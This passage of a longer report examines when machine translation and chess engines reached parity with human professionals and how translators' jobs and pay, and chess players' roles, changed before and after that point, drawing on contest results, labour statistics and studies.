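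The study covers only one language pair and one human translation, and a better or worse translator could have changed the ranking. The professionals also used a different marking scheme from the contest raters, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from expertise, time or method. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose own system was among the seven, though it ranked in the middle. Still, unlike in 2018, careful professionals did not overturn the result. The translations date from 2024, so the study supports parity in that year even though it appeared later.

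### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

WMT's organisers made the 2025 test deliberately difficult. They used software to pick news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts that machines were likely to translate badly, which should have favoured people, and they asked raters to judge passages within whole documents. Yet Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that at least one machine scored significantly higher than the human reference in nine of 15 language pairs, including English to Chinese, Czech, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian, and Czech to German. No machine did so in the other six, which were English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese to Chinese.

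Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading machine, beat the others in 14 language pairs and translated the main test set into every target language for about $250. It was also on general sale, unlike Microsoft's 2018 system.

Some of the human references may have been weak. Different agencies translated into different languages, and the Russian reference finished in the third group. Two AI judges also gave it the lowest marks of any reference. A contest like this compares machines with the translation a sponsor bought from an agency, not with the best a translator could do given time and a good fee. But ordinary agency work is a reasonable standard for judging when machines reached parity, because most clients would otherwise buy it.

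By 2026, the contest had partly stopped using unaided human translation as its standard. WMT (2026) told teams in its evaluation task that any references would be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built references from machine translations for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. Human references are slow and expensive to make, so the change does not show that human translators had fallen behind. But without human references, the 2026 contest cannot be used to date parity in those ten pairs.

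In some other language pairs, people did translate the 2026 texts from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked these translations 13th on average, while machine drafts that people had corrected ranked first or second in every pair where they appeared. If human raters agree, the best translation now comes from a person correcting a machine draft, whereas in Microsoft's 2018 test corrected machine output scored significantly below translation from scratch. The AI judge may favor translations that follow the structure of the source closely, as corrected machine drafts tend to, and the paper says that only human judgments can settle the question.

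Older tests have become too easy to distinguish between the best systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, reports that top systems have mostly "solved" a widely used set of 2024 texts for translation from English into 55 languages and dialects. The 2026 contest texts are significantly harder.

### Where parity is missing or unproven

**Languages with less data.** In 2025, the human translation into Icelandic scored 20 points higher than the best machine translation on a 100-point scale. No system averaged more than 11.5 points in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The four Maasai raters hardly agreed with one another, so this figure is a poor measure of the gap between machines and people, but it gives no sign of parity. A shortage of data does not fully explain the gaps, because the human translation was also alone in the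 top group for Japanese, which has plenty of training text.

Automatic scoring cannot fill the gaps in human evaluation for smaller languages. When Kanojia and colleagues used standard scoring software to choose the best of many machine translations into Kazakh, 54 of the 198 selected documents were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. The software gave high scores to fluent text without checking its language.

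**Literature.** Literary texts received the highest marks of any category in 2025, but Kocmi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that literature is easy to translate. They had too few stories to select difficult ones, and the English material was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction site. Raters looking for errors may also give high marks to a translation that contains none but loses the author's voice. The result suggests that machines can translate simple fiction without many mistakes, but it is not evidence that they match literary translators. Readers of literature care about style, which is close to fluency, and Popov and colleagues found that machines were behind on fluency.

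**Specialist terminology.** Contest organisers choose subjects that raters can judge without expert knowledge. This leaves out contracts, patents and medical documents, where errors are serious and choosing the right term matters most. In a 2026 contest on translating scientific texts from English to Turkish, models were still well behind human experts at using the terms that specialists had prescribed, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026).

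The WMT contests do not test live interpreting. Their closest category is speech, in which systems translate clips of 30 to 50 seconds from online videos. That category received the lowest marks in 2025, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. An interpreter at a hearing or in a clinic has a harder job, because they must often start before the speaker has finished, cannot go back to revise, and may have to ask what someone meant. Parity on written text is therefore weak evidence about interpreting.

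### Dates of parity by language and text type

To date parity fairly, an evaluation needs professionals or trained raters as judges, context beyond the single sentence, and a professional translation for comparison. "General text" in this table means news, social media, transcripts and similar material.

| Language and text | Date of parity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, news | Claimed in 2018, not sound | Professionals preferred the human version of whole articles |
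| English to German and Spanish, general text | 2024 | Human references finished mid-table |
| English to Russian, general text | 2024 overall, but not on fluency | 13 professionals rated the best machine level with the human |
| English to Chinese, Czech, Serbian and Ukrainian, and Czech to German, general text | By 2025 | Machines scored significantly higher on difficult texts |
| English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Korean, and Japanese to Chinese, general text | About 2025 or later | Human references were still in the top group |
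| English to Icelandic and Japanese, general text | Later than the 2025 contest | Human references were alone in the top group |
| Literary and specialist texts, live interpreting | No sound evidence of parity | Tests are narrow, unfavourable or missing |

For general text between widely used languages, machine translation therefore reached parity with professional translators in 2024 or 2025. The date could be as early as 2018 if crowd workers' ratings of isolated sentences are accepted, but the evidence doesn't support anything earlier. This matters for the parity view because translators' pay and job growth had begun to weaken years earlier.

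The end of the range is still uncertain. The contests leave out specialist material, which is much of what clients pay translators for, so their results don't rule out that machines already match people on it. The systems that lost to people in Icelandic and Japanese are more than a year old, and newer ones may have caught up.

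## Translators' work and pay since 2010

Professional translators remained measurably better than machines at translating general text until about 2024, but many buyers switched to machine translation before then. Google launched its translation service in 2006 and released it as a phone app in 2010. The output was often clumsy and sometimes wrong, but it was free and took a second. If AI replaced people only once it matched their quality, such a product should have done professional translators little harm.

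### Cities that took up Google Translate faster

Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that translator employment did worse in the American cities where Google Translate caught on faster. They measured adoption by each area's interest in the app. In an essay for the discussion forum Convoco, Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023 than expected without widespread use of the technology. Most of these jobs were never created, so the figure is not a count of dismissals. The official US count for 2023 was 78,300 jobs. If the two figures are comparable, the occupation would have been about a third larger without machine translation.

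Comparing cities by how much they use Google Translate can understate or overstate the app's effect on translators' jobs. A city that attracts immigrants may search for the app more and also hire more interpreters, which would hide part of the effect. A city whose translators are retiring may turn to the app because nobody is left to hire, which would exaggerate the effect. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the app but has no other connection with the demand for translators. In a hypothetical example, phone reception improves earlier in some cities because the land around them is flat. Flat land does not affect the demand for translators, so if translator jobs grow more slowly in those cities, the app is the likely reason. The method works only if the factor has no other route to the outcome, which researchers have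 to argue for because data cannot prove it.

They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the calculation in places or periods where the app should have had no effect. If an effect appears there too, something else is causing it. The link between the app and fewer translator jobs held up in both kinds of check.

The translation technology company wxrks objects that Google searches reflect what consumers do, while companies buy translation through contracts and agencies. That is a fair criticism, but a noisy measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. The company's more serious objection is that online marketplaces spread in the same years and made it easy to hire a translator in Brazil or Vietnam. If the cities that adopted the app quickly were also quick to hire abroad, some of the job losses the study attributes to the app would be jobs that moved overseas.

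The national total is also less certain than the direction of the effect. Comparing cities shows how much worse those that used the app heavily did than those that used it lightly. To get a national figure, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened in a city that didn't use the app, and no such city exists.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes found a similar pattern outside the profession. In areas with heavy use of machine translation, fewer job advertisements asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The slowdown was milder in IT and engineering. A hotel that once wanted a receptionist with good German may now hire one without it, and a count of translators would miss this drop in demand for language skills.

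### Google's switch to neural translation

In 2016 and 2017, Google replaced the software behind Google Translate with a neural network, a program that learns from examples and translates whole sentences instead of fragments. Quality improved sharply, at different times for different languages. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* (Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, 2023) used these differences in timing as a natural experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work.

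The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in language pairs that Google had switched with the change in pairs it had not yet switched. If, say, translation jobs fell by 25% in the switched languages and by 10% in the others over the same months, the method attributes the 15-point gap to the new software. Anything that affected all freelancers on the site equally, such as a weak economy or a change in fees, cancels out.

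The new software reduced the number of jobs that human translators completed. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, reports a fall of 13% to 20% for "analytic" translation, meaning ordinary texts that mainly convey information, and no fall for work in which a translator has to recreate a text for another culture. The paper's abstract describes, a little more cautiously, a weaker effect on tasks with cultural and emotional elements. Translators earned less because they had fewer jobs, while the price of a job did not change significantly.

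The method assumes that the languages Google switched first would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Google began with heavily used languages such as French, Spanish and Chinese, where competition among freelancers may have been changing for other reasons. Even so, this is better evidence than the comparison of cities, because it ties the loss of work to a specific improvement in one product.

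That product was well short of human parity, and it still scored far below professional translators in Microsoft's 2018 evaluation. Clients were replacing human translators with a free service that was clearly worse.

Job advertisements from the same years suggest less disruption. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in 10 countries between 2015 and 2019. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, by Lightcast, which supplied the data, describes little change overall. Vacancies in the United Kingdom fell between 2016 and 2017 and then held steady, and those in the United States and Canada rose between 2018 and 2019.

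The two findings are compatible. Vacancies are mostly for staff posts, and a client with a short document to translate can drop a freelancer more easily than an employer can abolish a post. Employers also advertise vacancies to replace people who leave, so vacancies can hold steady in an occupation that has stopped growing. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June 2024 that the feared mass loss of translators' jobs had still not happened.

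Freelance work fell much further after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI and jobs* summarises several studies of this period:

- Teutloff and colleagues analysed about 3 million job posts from a large freelance platform between January 2021 and September 2023. Demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI could replace ended up 20% to 50% below the level that earlier trends implied, and short jobs suffered most.
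- Qiao and colleagues found that translators completed fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers on the same kind of platform did more work and earned more. A general slump in freelancing would have hurt both groups.
- Liu and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell faster than the number of freelancers offering it, so those who stayed had to compete harder. The losses were largest in high-volume and lower-quality work.

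New translation projects advertised on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to a Financial Times report that used the Oxford Internet Institute's index of online work. These marketplaces cover a small part of the translation market, and their clients tend to want short, cheap jobs, so the figure probably overstates the loss across the profession.

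### What the official US figures cover

The US government's count of interpreters and translators has fallen for two years in a row. The 2023 figure is official data reported by Slator, a language-industry news site, and the later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The last two columns are calculated by applying the published share of self-employed workers to the total.

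| Year | Jobs | Self-employed share | Self-employed, approx. | Employees, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% | 25,100 | 53,200 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 27% | 20,300 | 55,000 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% | 20,700 | 53,200 |

The total fell by 4,400, or 5.6%, and by this calculation the whole fall was among the self-employed. That fits the evidence from freelance platforms. The result is fragile, though, because the Bureau rounds the shares and can survey few self-employed people in such a small occupation. The Bureau also revises its methods between editions, so part of any year's change may come from those revisions.

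The series has two larger flaws as a measure of displacement. It combines translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Demand for interpreters in hospitals, schools and courts could rise while demand for translators falls, and the total would show neither change. It also records freelancers poorly. Someone who has lost half their clients still counts as one self-employed translator, and the Bureau's pay figures exclude the self-employed.

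According to an earlier Slator report, there were 68,200 jobs in 2016, and the Bureau expected 80,300 by 2026. Steady growth between those figures would have meant about 76,700 jobs in 2023 and 79,100 in 2025. The actual count was slightly higher than this in 2023 but more than 5,000 lower in 2025.

The Financial Times dates the decline in translators' work and pay to about 2010, when growth in their numbers stalled and their relative pay began to fall. Its data cover only employees, whose number has fallen markedly in the past five years. Translators and interpreters' share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. Their typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time.

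The official medians seem to contradict this last point. The median interpreter or translator earned $60,170 in 2025, against $50,980 for all occupations. The choice of average probably explains the difference, because very high salaries in other occupations raise the mean for the whole economy. That mean was about $68,000 in 2024, against $64,950 for interpreters and translators. On both measures, interpreters' and translators' pay has fallen relative to pay in the whole economy. The median interpreter or translator earned 25% more than the median US worker in 2016, 20% more in 2024 and 18% more in 2025.

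### How post-editing lowers pay first

Agencies expect post-editing to go faster than translating from scratch, so they pay less for each word or minute of video. The client still gets text that a person has checked, so an agency can adopt post-editing long before it would trust machine translation alone.

Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English to Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts between Spanish, English and Estonian said that agencies in that field had cut rates per word by about half. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) gives typical rates of $0.05 to $0.15 per word for post-editing and $0.15 to $0.30 for human translation, but does not give a source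 for them.

Many translators say they cannot speed up enough to make up for lower rates. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that post-editing is "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because the translator has to examine the source and the machine's version together. The translators who complain most may be the most careful, since someone who skims the draft and fixes only obvious mistakes can work quickly, and the agency may not notice the difference.

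A made-up example shows why translators can lose pay before they lose jobs. A translator earns $0.20 a word and translates 2,500 words a day, for $500. The agency moves to post-editing at $0.10 a word, and the translator gets through 4,000 words a day, for $400. Text that used to take eight days of work now takes five. If lower prices lead clients to order 60% more text, every translator is still fully booked and the number of jobs doesn't change, but each translator earns 20% less. If orders stay flat, there is enough work for five translators out of eight, but the other three will probably accept fewer hours or lower rates for some time before they leave a profession that took them years to learn.

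Slow Boring's 2023 article *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reports that post-edited translation cost about 40% less than the traditional service and that customers had more documents translated as a result. At that discount, clients would have to order two-thirds more text to spend as much as before. The article also reports that rates per word had been flat for 10 to 12 years, so inflation had been cutting translators' real pay per word since about 2011.

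National figures from China fit this account. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (Fan, 2026) reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, a dean at Beijing International Studies University, who drew on the Chinese translation industry's 2026 report. Machines alone now deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs, and another 40% or so go through post-editing. The industry's output fell in 2025 while its workforce of about 6.9 million was growing at 0.9% a year, so more people were sharing less money. Peng points out that the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so the market as a whole may have grown, but little of those companies' revenue is likely to reach translators.

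Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work, and less skilled people take their place. Some companies that used post-editing have begun to drop the human check altogether because they are satisfied with the machine's output.

### What translators report

Surveys, such as the annual European Language Industry Survey of translation professionals, can reach the freelancers whom official statistics miss. The 2026 study *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* draws on the survey's 2025 edition, in which translators reported that clients often run the text through an AI tool themselves and send the output for correction. Clients then see the job as nearly finished and pay less for it. Correcting such a draft can take more work than translating from scratch, and translators widely consider the result worse. Translators in the study did find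 AI tools useful, mainly when they could choose when to use them.

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. More than three-quarters expected it to hurt their future income. Only about 800 members of all professions took part. People who have lost work have more reason to answer, so these percentages are probably too high for translators as a whole. Respondents may also blame AI for work they lost to a cheaper competitor. The translators reported these losses before there was any sound evidence of human parity.

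Reports from 2026 describe the same mixture of lost work and worse conditions. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, follows four translators. Good written translation paid 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017, and rates of 150 to 200 yuan or less are now common. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall because the earlier rate was for high-end work. Agencies have cut their rates several times since 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan each time, and some no longer pay for repeated text. The article attributes part of the decline to the pandemic and to foreign companies leaving China.

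Beginners suffer most in this account. Cheap, simple jobs used to give new translators the experience that better clients ask for. Machines now do many of those jobs, and clients choose veterans for the rest, so newcomers cannot get that experience. The loss of new translators will not show in the number of working translators until the current generation retires.

*Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, an American company that provides interpreting by telephone and video. They have kept their jobs while the company brings in AI, but they report heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

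### Translation that nobody would have paid for

Alongside these losses, machine translation has greatly increased the use of translation. eBay introduced its own system for translating listings, and *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* estimates that it raised exports on the site by 10.9%. Few of those sellers would have paid a translator for each listing, so the system probably took hardly any income from translators.

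Free machine translation can also create paid work. A business that uses it to find foreign customers may later need to pay for a contract or safety manual in their language. Frey reports that the US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, a rise of about 10%. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so unless the figures already allow for inflation, the industry shrank slightly in real terms. Paid demand did not collapse, but it did not grow nearly as fast as the use of machine translation.

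### Work that people have kept

People have kept most of the work in which a mistake can do serious harm or nobody can correct it in time. Most US states require court interpreters to hold a certificate, and an error in a patient's consent form can injure the patient and expose the hospital to a lawsuit. Live interpreting is further protected because listeners hear each sentence at once, so an agency cannot pay someone to post-edit it first.

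Huxiu's report shows how the market has divided. Its most successful interviewee, Anna, runs a small company that now concentrates on medical work. A day of interpreting earned 3,500 yuan in 2017, while a full day of high-end interpreting for a direct client now earns up to 8,000 yuan. She argues that AI cannot handle confidential meetings or the unpredictable exchanges of an important negotiation. At the cheaper end of the market, organisers of small and medium-sized events have replaced interpreters with automatic subtitles, and the number of interpreting jobs has fallen by at least 20%. Low-stakes buyers switched first and high-stakes buyers still pay for people, as expected if buyers weigh cost against expected errors.

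Literary translation has generally been safer than commercial work. Peng says that no reputable Chinese publisher would print an unedited machine translation. At the end of 2025, however, French translators' groups protested that Harlequin France, which publishes romance novels, was replacing its freelance translators with an agency that uses machine translation corrected by people. The publisher described this as a trial. Romance novels are short, cheap and numerous, so their publishers save a lot by switching and risk much less from a poor translation than publishers of prize-winning fiction do.

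### When displacement began

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Free machine translation becomes easy to get | 2006 on the web, 2010 as an app |
| US employee numbers almost stop growing and relative pay peaks | About 2010 |
| Freelance work falls in languages with neural translation | 2016–17 |
| Freelance demand falls much faster | After November 2022 |
| Official US job count falls | Between 2023 and 2025 |
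| Machines reach parity on general text in widely used languages | 2024 or 2025 |

In translation, displacement began years before the first sound evidence of parity, which counts against the view that parity predicts replacement. The evidence for a start in 2010 is weaker than the evidence for 2016 and 2017, because 2010 came just after a deep recession and coincided with the growth of online marketplaces, either of which could have slowed hiring. The fall in freelance work in 2016 and 2017 is much harder to attribute to other causes. It came at least seven years before parity, and before Microsoft's mistaken claim of parity in 2018.

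Human parity probably explains some of the freelancers' losses. Those who lost work may have been less skilled than the professionals in the evaluations, so AI may already have matched them, and the losses after ChatGPT's release were largest in lower-quality work. But most forecasts of parity concern professionals, and a forecaster who waited for that date would have missed the losses among everyone else. Parity also does not explain the effect of post-editing, which cut the pay of specialists in law and finance whom AI could not yet replace.

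Cost and availability do not fully explain translators' losses either. Google Translate was already free in 2010, so its price cannot explain why losses grew in 2016 and again after 2022. The main change was in quality. Each improvement made machine translation good enough for more buyers, who switched to it before it was as good as a professional.

Parity predicts when the number of translators began to shrink better than it predicts when they began to lose orders and pay. The official US total fell only after 2023, and the Financial Times' count of employees began to fall a couple of years earlier. A forecaster who expected both declines to start at parity would have been wrong by about three years on the number of translators and seven to fourteen years late on orders and pay.

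## Chess: machines far stronger, players still there

Cheap software took work from translators years before it matched them. In chess, machines overtook the best players decades ago, but professionals still compete for money. A chess player can be a competitor, practice opponent, analyst, coach, commentator or correspondence player, and machines took over some of these roles. They became practice opponents about 20 years before they could beat a world champion.

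The Elo rating system gives each player a number that rises after wins and falls after losses, and changes more when the result is a surprise. The gap between two players' numbers predicts the score, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three-quarters of the points in their games.

### How machines passed the best players

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a beginner's chess rating at around 1000 and a strong club player's at 1800. Machines took a long time to climb this scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts a program from 1957 at about 800, though its sources for that period are not very reliable, by its own account. Home chess computers went on sale in 1977. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster, a player with the highest title in chess, in a regular tournament game.

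Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985, told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!", according to Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. He beat Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, 4–2 in 1996 but lost the 1997 rematch in New York 3.5–2.5.

Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov in 1997 is weak evidence of human parity. *Escaping checkmate* (Edmonds, 2018) reports that IBM would not show Kasparov any of Deep Blue's earlier games, and that he missed a fairly simple way to draw the second game. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 between leading players and programs on ordinary computers were drawn. Programs won clearly in 2005 and again in 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost the last major match of this kind. Machines therefore reached parity with the best players between 1997 and 2006.

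The best chess program, Stockfish, had an estimated rating of 3642 in April 2025, according to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025). The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Taken literally, the 760-point gap means that Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in every 80 games against Stockfish. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but no elite player could now expect to win a single game.

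### When people and computers played best together

For about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, a person could still improve a machine's play. The engines of the time examined more than ten million positions a turn, while a grandmaster examined perhaps 100, but the engines were poor at long-term planning. After his defeat, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. People called these human-computer teams centaurs.

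The largest contests for human-computer teams were eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The University at Buffalo paper *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances by the teams with about the same number by computers playing alone in those years, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move the engine rated best, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. The human contribution was modest, and its size depended on the measure.

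*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed the same people through ordinary tournaments, tournaments for teams of people and engines, and tournaments in which engines played alone but people chose and tuned them. Strong players did better in the ordinary tournaments, but chess skill didn't predict results in the tournaments with engines. Those results depended on skill at choosing, tuning and working with the engines, which had no relation to ordinary chess ability, or even a negative one.

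Chess engines then stopped needing human help. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without the human chess knowledge that programmers had built into earlier engines. It beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In 2019 Wilkenfeld still wrote, in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, that teams of humans and computers were better than any computer alone. By the 2024 world championship, a former title challenger said in commentary that he was no longer sure a supercomputer with his help would be more useful than the supercomputer alone.

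Even where only the quality of the moves counted, people remained useful for one or two decades after a machine first beat the world champion. Forecasts of when AI will replace people should take this gap into account.

### The prediction that defeat would diminish chess

People worried about what computers would do to chess long before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) discussed whether computers would reduce chess to a formula, and suggested that computers might end up in their own tournaments. Before Kasparov played Deep Blue, commentators thought that a loss for him would diminish chess as a pursuit, according to Morris's *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess* (2016). A New Zealand newspaper's chess columnist made a better forecast after Deep Thought's victory in 1988, doubting that the world's leading players were "all out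 looking for alternative employment over Christmas" (Papers Past's *'Deep Thought' in chess*).

The gloomy prediction failed, though some of the usual evidence against it is weaker than it looks.

Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in late 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures show a boom in online chess, but not how many more people play chess overall, because many accounts are dormant and the site did not exist in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

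There were fewer than 100 grandmasters in 1972 and more than 900 by 2005, and about 2,000 people have now earned the title. Players keep it for life, so the total would grow even if fewer people qualified each year. The total also doesn't show how many grandmasters make a living from chess.

**Prize money.** Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. The prize fund for the world championship match was $1 million in 2006 and $2.5 million in 2024. After inflation, the 2024 fund was worth little more than a third of the 1990 one. Professionals also earn money outside the title match. Anicker reports that there have been more tournaments, bigger prize funds and new income from streaming in recent years. One contender for the 2024 title said he would not have played in the qualifying tournament if he could not make videos about his games.

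Chess.com recorded 14 million page views during the 2016 world championship. Since then, online broadcasts with expert commentary have made elite games accessible to people who could not have followed them from a printed list of moves.

Interest in chess jumped around the 1997 Deep Blue match, then changed little for about a decade. The big increases came much later, when the pandemic kept people at home from March 2020 and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a series about a fictional chess prodigy, that October. Netflix said that 62 million households watched some of the series in its first four weeks. Popular players were also streaming their games on Twitch at the time.

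Engines contributed to this growth but did not determine when it happened. They had been stronger than every human player for more than a decade before the boom, and draughts had no comparable boom after machines overtook its best players in the 1990s. Engines made chess easier to watch and to learn. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer who built a popular site for following Carlsen's games, told Wilkenfeld that televised chess worked in Norway because a Norwegian was playing and because computer analysis made the games dramatic. Without Carlsen, the analysis would probably have had a small audience, though no study has separated the two effects.

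Engines may also have made some elite games duller. Players now arrive with long openings they have checked by computer, and all 12 regular games of the 2018 world championship were draws. Fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches had a winner, according to The Spectator. Engines are not the only cause. Draws had been getting more common since 1850, and one analysis found a slight fall after about 1990. Organisers have responded with shorter games and with Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position to make memorised openings useless.

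### Which chess roles machines took over

| Role | What machines took over | When | Machines compared with the best people at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Nothing | Never | Level from 1997–2006, now far stronger |
| Practice opponent | Many games against people | From 1977 | Far weaker |
| Analyst or second | Calculation and checking | 1990s and 2000s | Close, then stronger |
| Coach | Finding mistakes | Mainly after 2000 | Stronger at finding moves, weaker at explaining them |
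| Commentator | Judging who is winning | From 2014 | Far stronger |
| Correspondence player | Most of the choice of moves | 2000s to about 2020 | Stronger, then far stronger |

### Home chess computers as practice opponents

Practice opponents are the best test in chess of the view that machines must reach human parity before they replace people, because cheap chess computers were on sale for 20 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *Pity the Poor Chess Computer Buyer* (Perkins, 2001), written in the mid-1980s, describes early machines that gave away pieces, took far too long to move and sometimes made illegal moves. Many buyers returned them or put them away in a closet.

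Sales took off with the Chess Challenger 7, which cost less than $120 and had a rating of about 1150, a little above a beginner's. Perkins says that more than 250,000 people bought one, while the Chess Programming Wiki puts total sales at about 600,000. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) reports that worldwide sales of chess computers rose from about 300,000 in 1979 to 1.4 million in 1981. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Chess Boards* attributes the Chess Challenger range's instant success to its novelty.

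Gaessler and Piezunka tested whether chess computers replaced human opponents. Players in Western Europe could buy the computers from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union effectively could not until 1989, so the researchers compared the two groups' tournament results between 1970 and 2000. The groups' results followed similar trends before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap closed after 1989. On average, access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points, enough to make a player rated 2000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent.

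Other differences between the West and the Soviet Union could have produced a gap, but several details point to the machines. Early models always opened the same way when they had the white pieces, so people usually took white themselves, and Western players' moves improved more with white than with black. That difference could still be chance. The other evidence is stronger:

- Only players weaker than the best machine on sale that year benefited.
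- The benefit was larger in countries that held few chess events for their number of players. Where events were more common by one standard deviation, a standard measure of spread, it was about 25% smaller.
- Players with access to the machines entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that they had used some tournaments as practice.

The machines were also worse opponents than people in a way that ratings do not capture. They rarely made the sudden blunders that tired or distracted people make, and players who had access to them became worse at punishing such blunders in human opponents. People accepted them anyway because they were always available. A columnist for Compute! (1992) explained that he never had anyone near his level to play except in tournaments, but could play his computer whenever he wanted.

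Machines began to replace human practice opponents about two decades before they reached parity with the best players, the standard set earlier. A defender of the parity view could reply that a machine should be compared with an opponent of the buyer's own strength, so a beginner's machine needed only to play like a beginner. The results partly support this reply. The weakest tournament players in the study were rated about 1800, while the best home machines of 1979 played at about 1500. Machines good enough to help such players arrived only in the 1980s, and the measured benefit grew during that decade.

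Cost and availability still explain more of what happened than strength does. The difference between countries shows that people with a good opponent nearby had less to gain from an equally strong machine than people without such an opponent. The internet later made human opponents nearly as easy to find as machines, and much of chess sites' business is now pairing people with each other. Engines became vastly stronger over the same years, so people would have moved further towards machines if strength had decided their choice.

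This displacement cost people little income, since most practice opponents played for nothing. Some of the machine's games were also new use.

### Analysts, coaches and commentators

A second is an assistant a player hires to help prepare for an opponent. When Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky for the world title in 1972, unfinished games were adjourned after five hours, and the seconds analysed the position before play resumed the next day. Organisers have since dropped adjournments because an engine would find the best line as soon as the players left the hall.

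Machines took over the calculations done by seconds, the assistants who help players prepare, at about the time machines reached human parity. Kasparov began using a computer database of past games in 1987, but he found the engines of the early 1990s "not very useful for serious training". The grandmaster Judit Polgár told Wilkenfeld that by the early 2000s, players who did not consult engines fell behind. Players still hire seconds, who now run the engines, compare their evaluations and pick lines that suit the player. Players want the best moves and have no reason to pay extra because a person found them, so human work survives only where it adds something to the engines' analysis.

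Coaching has changed less. An engine can show a student every mistake, how serious it was and what to play instead, at almost no cost. Stafford describes research on 125 years of professional games, which found that the share of moves matching an engine's choice rose faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with computers. Better books, databases and online opponents could explain part of that rise. But engines don't explain their choices in terms a student can use in the next game. Amateurs often know the best move without understanding it, and teachers can still charge to explain it. Reliable figures on coaches' fees and hours are lacking, so the size of any loss is unknown.

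Chess commentators kept their jobs by deferring to engines. At the 2013 world championship, the official commentators worked without engines, and any viewer with a computer at home could see when they were wrong. From 2014, broadcasts added an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board that shows which side is better according to an engine, and by how much. Commentators could see the evaluation but not the recommended move, so they still had to work out the reason for it. Anicker studied about 271 hours of commentary and found that commentators now withdraw or soften a judgment when it conflicts with the engine's evaluation. They praise moves that the engine rates poorly as good "practically speaking".

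The number of commentating jobs still appears to have grown. The audience is larger, and people who are not especially strong players can now narrate elite games because engines do the most expert part of the work, which is judging the positions.

### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. In over-the-board tournaments, consulting an engine is cheating. The game and the engines are the same in both, so comparing them shows how much the rule on engine use matters.

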